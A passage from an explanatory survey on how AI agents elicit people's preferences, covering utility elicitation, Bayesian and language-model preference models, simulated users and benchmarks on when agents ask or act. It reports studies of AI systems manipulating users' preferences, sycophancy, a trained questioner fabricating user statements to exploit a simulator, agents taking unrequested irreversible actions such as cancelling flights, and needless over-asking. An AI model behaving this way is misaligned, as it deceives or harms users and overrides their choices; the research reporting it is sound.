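so v must lie exactly halfway between s and t in utility. For example, if $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the agent asks what prize would make a 76% chance of winning it as good as a 24% chance of $100. If the answer is $45, then $45 has utility 0.5. The agent can use that figure to find the amounts with utilities 0.25 and 0.75, and so on. The idea comes from the trade-off method of Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*.

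In Hines and Larson's simulations, the actual loss had typically fallen to about 0.01 by the fifth question of this kind. But the agent needed about 14 questions beforehand to find p*, and all the simulated people answered exactly. Hines and Larson doubt that real people could compare such lotteries precisely enough. The method also needs outcomes that vary continuously, as money does, whereas nobody can name a flat exactly halfway between two others.

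The correction also involves a value judgement. Hines uses prospect theory to interpret people's answers but still recommends whatever maximises their expected utility. This protects someone who exaggerates a 5% risk because they misjudge it, but if they give the risk extra weight because they dread it, the agent is overruling something they care about. The correction assumes that a stable utility function underlies the distorted answers. It can't explain why titration and ping-pong disagree, because such a function would give the person the same point of indifference in both.

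### Finding out by trying

People can also be uncertain about their own utility, just as an agent can. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot called their theory of this "adaptive utility". Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) describes someone buying lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. The person's true tastes depend on an unknown "state of mind". They assign a probability to each possible state and judge each option by its average utility over the states, as an agent does when it holds probabilities over someone's preferences. They update the probabilities after tasting the fruit.

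For a single lunch, the uncertainty changes nothing, because the person picks whichever option is better on average. Over several lunches, it can be worth trying the one that looks worse. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 and a banana is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55. Two apples give 1.20. If the person tries a banana first, they can have another if they like it and go back to apples if they don't, which gives

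0.55 + (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.30

An agent could value a month's trial of a long commute in the same way. Asking questions would not be a good substitute, because the person doesn't know the answer yet.

Houlding mentions some evidence that people reason like this. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane analysed the laundry detergent purchases of 3,000 households. A model in which buyers tried brands partly to learn about them explained the purchases slightly better than one in which buyers considered only the next use. Houlding is more sceptical of Cyert and DeGroot's claim that the theory explains fashions, which more likely reflect real changes in taste. Adaptive utility assumes that a person's true preferences never change and form a complete ranking that exists before the person discovers it. The theory therefore can't represent options that someone can't rank, or preferences that form only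 when someone is asked about them.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Trying every option is often impractical, but an agent can teach people enough to form an opinion. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. This person can't say what depth they want, however politely the agent asks. Saracay and colleagues' model of such users, CoPref, borrows three categories from the economics of information:

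- Search features, such as price and size, are ones the person can already judge. A question is enough.
- Experience features are ones the person recognises on seeing them, so the agent has to show examples.
- Credence features require technical knowledge. Someone choosing between viscose and lyocell, two fabrics, needs an explanation first.

Saracay and colleagues tested the model on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person saw a question about each of ten features, such as neckline and material, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so a shop can't decide in advance which features need explaining.

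The study was small, and it counted any preference a person typed as a success. It didn't check whether people would give the same answer a week later or like the sweater more. It also had no group that was asked the same question again without help, so some people might have answered the second time anyway.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model acts as a shopping assistant for simulated users of this kind. It has 100 users for each of its clothing, film and book catalogues. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The assistant succeeds if the user picks the target, which is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly.

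| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Poor searching alone does not explain the assistants' low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to work them out through conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when users could answer questions about every feature, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are better evidence of where these assistants went wrong than of what AI can do now.

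The five models rarely taught the user anything. None explained technical features without being asked, and none helped users form more than 54% of their possible preferences. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. GPT-5.2 also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and spent more effort on searching, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini held longer conversations and did better on films and books. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the user's past ratings did not help the two models that had it.

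The simulated users are simpler than real ones. A single suitable example or explanation is always enough for them to form a preference, and they never forget or revise it. Saracay and colleagues used purchase histories to assign features to categories, and some of the results are odd. For example, every simulated clothes shopper needs to see examples before deciding whether a garment should be waterproof. A language model played the users and also decided which features the assistant had mentioned. In a check, it correctly identified the features in questions only 74% of the time.

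The most important simplification is that the right item is fixed before the conversation starts. In the terms of the table at the start of this section, these users have yet to discover their preferences. The assistant may fail to teach them, but it can't change what they prefer.

### When does help become manipulation?

Real assistants can change what people want. If someone's w is 0.5, the agent's best offer is flat C, with a utility of 0.6. If the agent can persuade them to care mostly about the commute, so that w rises to 0.9, flat A will give them 0.9. An agent rewarded for how satisfied people are afterwards therefore gains by pushing them towards extreme preferences. Pushing them to care mostly about low rent would work just as well.

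*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this incentive by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at each step will always convert him if there are more than two steps.

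A system that judges everything by what a person wanted at the start can keep that person from changing. If a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep supplying theories so that he never loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They expect a therapy chatbot to behave similarly if it is trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, even if the client would later have questioned those patterns.

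The original Bob and the converted Bob disagree about which policy is best, and the mathematics can't determine which of them is right. The same numbers could describe influence that looks like a good education. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's objective, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

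Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI can't avoid influencing people either. They point out that measuring a preference can change it, and that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. They propose that designers control how AI changes people's preferences, so that the changes rest on good evidence, stay within limits and have the person's approval on reflection. Approval alone is a weak safeguard, because Bob also approves once he has been converted.

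Other papers judge influence by whose purposes it serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. Suppose two agents each raise a person's w from 0.5 to 0.9. One explains the effects of both long commutes and high rents, while the other earns a secret commission on flat A and mentions only the commutes. By these standards, only the second would be manipulative. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual version of this "preference laundering", because the system ends up satisfying wishes that it created for its own purposes.

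Whether an agent serves the user's own goals is a usable test only if some of those goals are already settled. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. An agent that explains lug depth to a hiker helps them form a new preference, and it can judge that help by a goal the hiker already has, such as not slipping. The test is much less useful when the conversation changes the user's commitments or values, as it does for Bob.

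Transparency doesn't remove an AI adviser's influence on people's preferences. In an experiment described in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people clearly noticed when an AI adviser tailored its arguments to their circumstances, but their rankings still moved towards its recommendation. People may also miss the influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared neutral agents with agents that had hidden objectives, and participants rated them about equally. The agents with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even without instructions on which tactics to use.

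*Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends that an adviser's interface always show what outcome it is promoting, whose objective that is and which personal details it used. It also recommends that evaluators measure influence as the change from a person's initial judgement. The agent with the three flats could record what the person said about commuting before it explained anything, and show them that answer next to their current one before they sign a lease.

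## How do language models turn conversation into a model of preferences?

A conversational assistant can ask about anything, but it still has to turn the replies into a choice. It can keep the transcript and use a language model to predict from it what the person would want. Or it can use the language model only to phrase questions and interpret replies, and represent the person's preferences in a separate model, such as a probability distribution over w in the flats example.

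Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested the first way. They recruited 388 people and gave each one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others labelled examples or wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. On all three subjects, it predicted better after asking yes-or-no questions than after reading a paragraph, although the study was too small to establish this for stealing bread. People also found these questions less demanding than writing a paragraph. The paragraphs were sometimes wrong as well as incomplete. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one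 ending in .edu.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with the Bayesian methods described earlier. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program keeps a probability distribution over how much the reader cares about each feature. It picks the comparison with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 puts it into words. About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between the two articles in each of 15 pairs of real news articles.

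OPEN's program predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did when both were given the same questions and answers. But GPT-4's predictions were far better with open-ended questions than with comparisons, and OPEN's program could not use answers to open-ended questions.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that keeps a belief about each item instead of each feature. Every film starts with one imaginary "like" and one imaginary "dislike", which gives an average utility of 0.5. The system picks a film that looks promising or whose utility is uncertain, and a language model writes a yes-or-no question based on its description. Suppose the user says yes to a children's film. A second model estimates how well each film's description fits that preference. If *The Lion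 King* scores 0.9, it gains 0.9 of a like and 0.1 of a dislike, and its average rises to 1.9 / 3 = 0.63. In tests using only simulated users, PEBOL scored up to 0.27 after ten questions, compared with 0.17 for the best plain language model, on a measure that gives 1 for ranking the right item first, 1/2 for second and so on, down to tenth.

### One message through GUIDE

*GUIDE* extends OPEN's approach to more kinds of question, including free text. It holds 200 weighted guesses, called particles, about how much each consideration matters to the user. For the flats, each particle is a value of w. It draws each consideration's starting importance from an exponential distribution. With two considerations on the same scale, this makes every w from 0 to 1 equally likely, as assumed in the flats example.

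Each type of question has its own likelihood, a formula for how probable an answer is under each particle. For a choice between two flats, the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with T = 0.5. For "Does the commute matter more to you than the rent?", it is a similar formula applied to the weights on commute and rent. In every case, the system adds the log-likelihood of the answer to each particle's log weight, so all the answers accumulate in one distribution.

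Suppose the user types "I can't face an hour on the train."

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scores the message against every consideration the system is tracking. It might return a high positive score for the commute and zero for the rent.
2. The system turns the scores into evidence of limited strength. Suppose it adds 2 × (w − 0.5) to each particle's log weight. A particle at w = 0.9 gains 0.8 and one at w = 0.1 loses 0.8, so the first becomes about five times as probable as the second.
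3. After rescaling, the average w has risen from 0.50 to 0.66. Flat A now has an expected utility of 0.66 against 0.60 for flat C, so it becomes the recommendation. The chance that A is the best flat has risen from 40% to 64%.
4. If the message also mentions something new, such as noise, the language model can propose it as another consideration. The system accepts it only if the data on the flats can measure it, it doesn't duplicate an existing consideration, and the features that make it up don't pull against each other.

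Everything after the first step is arithmetic, so a misreading in that step carries through to the recommendation. The sign of a weight is easy to confuse. In one of the paper's examples, a higher weight on "risk tolerance" favours lower-risk portfolios, while in another, willingness to take risks counts as evidence for a higher weight. Used together, these definitions would steer investors who are willing to take risks towards lower-risk portfolios. But a developer can see and correct such an error, because both definitions are written down.

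If the user says they will never pay more than £1,500 a month, the system can record a hard rule and remove every flat above that rent, whatever its score. A soft rule instead makes conflicting particles less probable. Suppose the user is 80% confident that the commute should count for at least half. A particle at w = 0.3 falls short by 0.2, so its log weight drops by 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which cuts its probability by about a quarter before rescaling. If the user's own choices keep breaking a hard rule, the system demotes it, so one careless statement need not permanently exclude the best flat.

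For at least the first two turns, *GUIDE* only looks for relevant considerations. It then adds survey data about similar people and starts refining the weights. From then on, it picks the question with the highest information gain about the ranking of the options, rather than about w. The three flats have four possible rankings, and the message about the train reduces their entropy from 1.72 to 1.48 bits. This measure ignores differences in w that leave the ranking unchanged, but it can still favour a useless question, such as one that settles only which flat comes second.

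The system prepares to stop once the ranking entropy has stayed low and steady for several turns. It then asks the user to make a few more comparisons, choosing those most likely to change its recommendation. If the recommendation changes, it resumes questioning.

### Recommending portfolios to simulated investors

*GUIDE* tested its method on a choice among 75 investment portfolios. Claude Sonnet 5 played five investors, from an aggressive young one to a cautious retiree, each with hidden weights that determined the best portfolio. The table gives the average regret over 50 simulations for each investor.

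| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | *GUIDE* without survey data or discovery | *GUIDE* with comparisons only, after discovery | Full *GUIDE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

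The full system did best up to turn 5, but its regret then doubled. By turn 15, its regret was three times that of the comparison-only version and slightly higher than that of the most basic version. The developers attribute this to late questions of a type the system hasn't used recently, which can look informative but disturb a distribution that already fits well. In normal use, the stopping rule should end the conversation before that happens, but the comparison ran every method for all 15 turns.

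The developers attribute the low initial regret to both the survey data and the search for relevant considerations. But a version with the survey data and no search began with a regret of 0.444, no better than the version with neither. The search therefore seems to matter more, although no version used the search without the survey data.

The comparison with older systems is also uneven. *GUIDE* used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The investors' hidden utilities were weighted sums of portfolio features, which is close to the form *GUIDE* assumes. *GUIDE* had a smaller advantage over plain GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, which each interviewed the investors directly with either open-ended questions or comparisons. It reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for the aggressive young investor and the retiree, but was only competitive for the other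 three.

### Using what other people want

CAPE, the system in Bose, Li and colleagues' *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), relies much more on earlier users. It chooses how to answer a question from someone it has no information about. A physiotherapist and a patient who both ask about back pain need different answers, and neither is likely to say which they are.

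CAPE first learns which preferences tend to go together from complete preference profiles. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks a new user about five of the 15 criteria relevant to the task, choosing the next question by information gain or by picking the criterion whose prediction is most uncertain. Each answer also changes its predictions for criteria it hasn't asked about. In one example, it next asks about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if the user wants that tone.

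GPT-4.1 wrote the final answers from the predicted profiles and rated how well those answers suited each simulated user. On the scale below, 0% is the score for an answer written without knowledge of the user, and 100% is the score for one written from the user's full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an 8-billion-parameter language model to ask | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
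| Training that model to ask by reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Assuming average preferences, with no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE has only about 12,000 parameters, but its five questions added only about five points to the 75.5% overall score of an assistant that asked nothing and assumed average preferences. Choosing the questions carefully contributed little to this gain, since it saved one question compared with asking at random. The model trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the average on three of the four subjects. In mathematics, it asked everyone the same questions regardless of their answers.

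*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to train a model to ask questions. The method starts with a complete profile of a film-watcher. A language model removes the most specific fact, such as a limited interest in animated musicals, and writes a question that would recover it. It repeats this with favourite directors, then humour, and so on until the profile is empty. Each step yields a training example that pairs a partial profile with the question to ask next. A second model learns these pairs in reverse order, so it begins by asking about genres and works towards details.

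In the test, a simulated user used a hidden profile to answer up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the reconstructed profile with the original. Training raised two measures of shared wording, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. But a profile can share most of its wording with the original and still lack the one fact that decides which film to recommend, and the test didn't include recommendations. The method also keeps no probabilities, so it can't calculate whether the next answer would change anything.

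VISTA (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's values from survey answers. It summarises the person in 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. A small network turns this summary into an adjustment to the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3 8B, which then answers new questions as that person would. VISTA chooses the survey question that should reveal the most about the answers it will later have to predict. It stops when the information expected from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that expected from the first.

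Xu and colleagues tested this on answers that 848 people in the United States and Britain had already given to the World Values Survey. VISTA asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions and achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would have brought. It achieved 70% after just two questions. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions and achieved 31%. VISTA did less well on a second survey, PrimeX, where it asked a quarter of the questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement.

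The test used real people's answers, but nobody had a conversation with VISTA. Xu and colleagues also point out that people's survey answers can differ from their behaviour. Someone who agrees that the environment matters more than economic growth may still choose the cheaper flight.

### What does a separate preference model add?

The most obvious benefit of a separate preference model is better predictions, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. In the OPEN study, the separate model beat GPT-4 when both had the same answers. Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with putting all of a person's answers into Llama's prompt. VISTA was 2.6 percentage points more accurate on the World Values Survey, but the two were nearly tied on the survey's most contested questions and on PrimeX. VISTA's largest advantage, nearly ten points, was on invented food preferences. CAPE's lead over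 a prompted model was very large, but the prompted model had no data on other users, and those data alone accounted for most of the gap.

The language models in these three comparisons were also old or small. *GUIDE* had a narrower lead over Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that newer models gain less accuracy from a separate preference model.

A separate model also helps the agent manage the conversation. In the OPEN study, one participant complained that GPT-4 kept asking the same question in the same way, and another felt it was following its own agenda. An explicit distribution lets the agent calculate which answers would still be informative and when to stop. It also lets a developer check why the system made a recommendation.

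People may not be able to supply the weights themselves, even if they write clearly. In the OPEN study, participants ranked the ten features by importance, but the weights OPEN had learned from a few comparisons predicted their choices of articles better than their rankings did.

The main drawback is that the preference model can't represent anything its designer or the language model left out. A transcript keeps a remark about a noisy street, but the preference model loses it if no feature matches. *GUIDE* can add considerations during the conversation, but only ones it can measure with its data on the options.

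Learning about the individual may also matter less than learning about people in general. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models' responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model trained on their own earlier ratings to an untrained model or one with a description of them in its prompt, but they only marginally preferred it to a model trained on everyone's ratings. Both trained models were also more sycophantic, which people rewarded in these short conversations.

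### Can a language model stand in for the user?

The figures for PEBOL, *GUIDE*, CAPE and the question-writing model all come from simulated users. Li and colleagues had already found in 2023 that GPT-4 imitated people well when the subject was articles or email addresses, but not when it was moral reasoning.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each of the 530 participants. The simulation ranked the four models in broadly the right order, but its judgements matched each participant's far less well than participants' judgements matched their own. The simulated users also raised different topics from real people, resembled each other much more, and were more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. Simulations like this are therefore better evidence of which of two designs works better on average than of how well either would serve a particular person.

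Even comparisons between designs may not hold when real people replace simulated users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two methods of learning someone's writing style from their edits. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 real people, one method brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other did, but all eight people using it seem to have just cut sentences, perhaps because they were tired. When editing for children, GPT-4o also wrote much longer and simpler summaries than people did, averaging 157 tokens (words or parts of words) against 88.

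That study was small, and Gröner and Chiou excluded more than half of the people who finished it, mostly for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged. Larger studies also find that simulated users are too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same set of 165 tasks, which they worked through with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely ambiguous or frustrated, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing and found a large gap in behaviour. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed it somewhat.

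The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one remedy, in which Naous and colleagues trained simulators on real people's conversations instead of telling an assistant to act like a user. Assistants appeared to perform substantially worse with these simulators. The survey also cites Seshadri and colleagues, who found that simulators imitate some demographic groups and dialects less faithfully than others. An interview method tuned on simulated users could work worst for the people they imitate badly, and a good average score would not show this.

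Most of these flaws probably make the systems in this section look better than they are. *GUIDE*'s regret of 0.038 after five turns was measured with a client whose weights exist before the conversation and never change. Real clients may be as inconsistent as the people in the previous section's experiments, and they may stop replying after the third question.

An assistant that trains with a simulated user can also learn to exploit it. CAPE's simulated users gave only minimal answers. When Bose and colleagues replaced them with more talkative ones, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

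## Do AI agents know when to ask and when to act?

A question is worthless if the agent would choose the same option whatever the answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turned this idea into a test for language models. Let P be what the agent knows about someone's preferences, and let Γ(p) be the set of options that would be acceptable if their complete preferences were p. The options that are acceptable in every possible case are

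R = ∩ Γ(p), over all complete preferences p that are consistent with P

If at least one option is acceptable under every set of preferences the person might have, the agent should choose such an option without asking. If no option is acceptable under all of them, but each set has some acceptable option, the agent should ask what the person prefers. If no option meets the person's requirements under any of these sets, learning more about their preferences can't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

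| What the agent knows | Best flat | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| w is between 0.41 and 0.59 | C | Act: choose C |
| w is between 0.5 and 1 | C if w is below 0.6, A if it is above | Ask: "A or C?" |
| Commute and rent must both score at least 0.8 | None qualifies | Relax: suggest dropping the rent requirement, which would allow A |

This rule is stricter than the ones in earlier sections. In the second row, an agent that considered the burden of answering might recommend A without asking, since knowing w exactly would add only 0.01 to expected utility if all the values are equally likely. Ignoring that burden gives Li, Lin and colleagues tasks with a single right step that a program can check.

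### Asking when the answer wouldn't matter

The test consists of matched pairs of tasks. In one pair, four residents must share one of four apartments. They want to avoid anyone's worst options, so the rule is to find the lowest rank any resident gives each apartment, then pick the apartment for which that rank is highest.

| Resident | Apartments, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
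| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the agent doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1, it should choose apartment 1 without asking, because apartment 1 wins either way. But if it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it has to ask, because apartment 2 would win if resident 1 preferred it.

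Other pairs leave open how to combine the rankings, or add requirements. With a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes, only apartment 3 qualifies, so the agent should choose it. With a rent limit of 7,000, no apartment qualifies, and the agent should propose raising one of the limits.

There are 4,320 tasks, which also cover scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of people. In half of them the right step is to act. These are the results for the three strongest of the four models tested:

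| Model | Right step | Both halves of a pair right | Errors where it should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% | 303 of 321 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% | 244 of 367 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 87.25% | 76.39% | 468 of 551 |

Astra made only 18 errors on the 2,160 tasks that called for a question or a changed requirement. Its lower score on pairs does not indicate another weakness, because it would have scored 85.28% if its errors on the two halves of each pair were unrelated.

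One of Claude's unnecessary questions was whether someone preferred option T3 or T4. Option T2 was the best choice in one case and tied for best with T4 in the other, so Claude could have chosen T2 without asking.

However, the models' decisions depended heavily on how the prompt specified the answer. When Li, Lin and colleagues spelled out the response format, including what each field should contain, Astra's score on 540 new pairs rose from 76.67% to 98.33%, and Claude's rose from 77.41% to 87.22%. On pairs from the main test, Astra's score rose only from 85.74% to 89.17%, but it reached 95.19% when the prompt also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possibility.

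Some of the apparent over-asking may therefore come from unclear instructions. The original apartment prompt called the action field an "allocation/matching object", which may not have made it clear that the model could simply name an apartment.

### Acting when a question was needed

Other studies have found the opposite problem. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But when the models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

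These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models were old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on tasks where a mistake can do more damage, such as managing bookings and sending payments in a simulated environment. It used 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one where it should hold back, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and held back in 59.1% of those where they should. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

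Contradictory instructions were especially difficult. The models completed about 90% of the consistent versions of the tasks but held back in only 41% of the contradictory ones. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Only some of the tasks involve unclear wishes, and others involve broken tools or conflicting records, so the overall score doesn't measure how well agents ask about preferences.

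An agent that acts on a wrong guess may appear to have succeeded. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed information from agents' instructions or made it ambiguous. Agents completed far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. A user who forgot to mention a rent limit, for example, might receive a signed lease and discover later that the rent is too high.

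### How can agents ask both too much and too little?

Part of the explanation is that the prompt in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* identifies exactly which preference is missing and lists asking as one of four possible steps. The model only has to determine whether the missing preference matters, whereas in ordinary requests it first has to detect that one is missing.

GPT-6 Astra asked too often in the first situation, but it seldom asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for varied simulated users. These users often left out requirements when they wanted information. Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of such cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. For tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, mostly for confirmation, and in 16% when the user told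 them to go ahead.

The developer's prompt can also push the same model from one error to the other. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous questions from the dataset that Su and Cardie used, with a simulated user who had one interpretation in mind. They compared no guidance, an instruction to ask whenever the model detected ambiguity, and a prompt they refined by looking for recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations.

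| Average per conversation | No guidance | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (later ones count more) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Correct final answers | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask prevented most wrong assumptions, but made conversations more than twice as long and slightly reduced the number of correct answers. The refined prompt did better overall, although most conversations still contained at least one fault.

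The burden of a question on the user and the harm a mistake could do also affect how often agents ask, at least when the prompt mentions them. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing information was critical and the user was a supervisor. It asked 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the prompt described a busy executive who should not be disturbed. Agents seem less able to judge these factors for themselves. Liu and colleagues found that models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only required a report, so they were no more careful when an error could be irreversible.

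An agent can ask unnecessary questions and still fail to ask necessary ones in the same conversation. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 43 planning tasks. In one, the agent schedules rides for two vehicles, and the user knows several facts missing from the agent's records. One is that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Another is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan. A program identifies the facts that matter by calculating minimax regret, which here means the loss that the safest plan could still lead to if the agent didn't know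 whether a given fact was true.

Four leading models discovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. Unlike in most real conversations, the person in this test is allowed to answer only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" learns nothing.

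### Rewarding useful questions

Developers can train a model to ask better questions by rewarding it according to what the answers reveal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent that handles customer service requests. During training, the developers know the user's true goal, which they write out as text. The reward for a question is

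average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

where each average runs over the tokens of the goal. If an answer raises the probability of every token from 0.4 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.22. A question that makes the goal harder to predict has a negative reward, and asking nothing scores zero, so the model learns to stay silent when it has nothing useful to ask. The simulated user reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague ones.

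Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly reduced the success rate of the agent it was helping. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. An agent that received the user's full intentions at the start succeeded only 18% of the time, so most of the remaining failures had causes other than not knowing what the user wanted. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The tests were small, so the average gain of 5.4 percentage points on airline bookings amounts to fewer than three of the 50 tasks.

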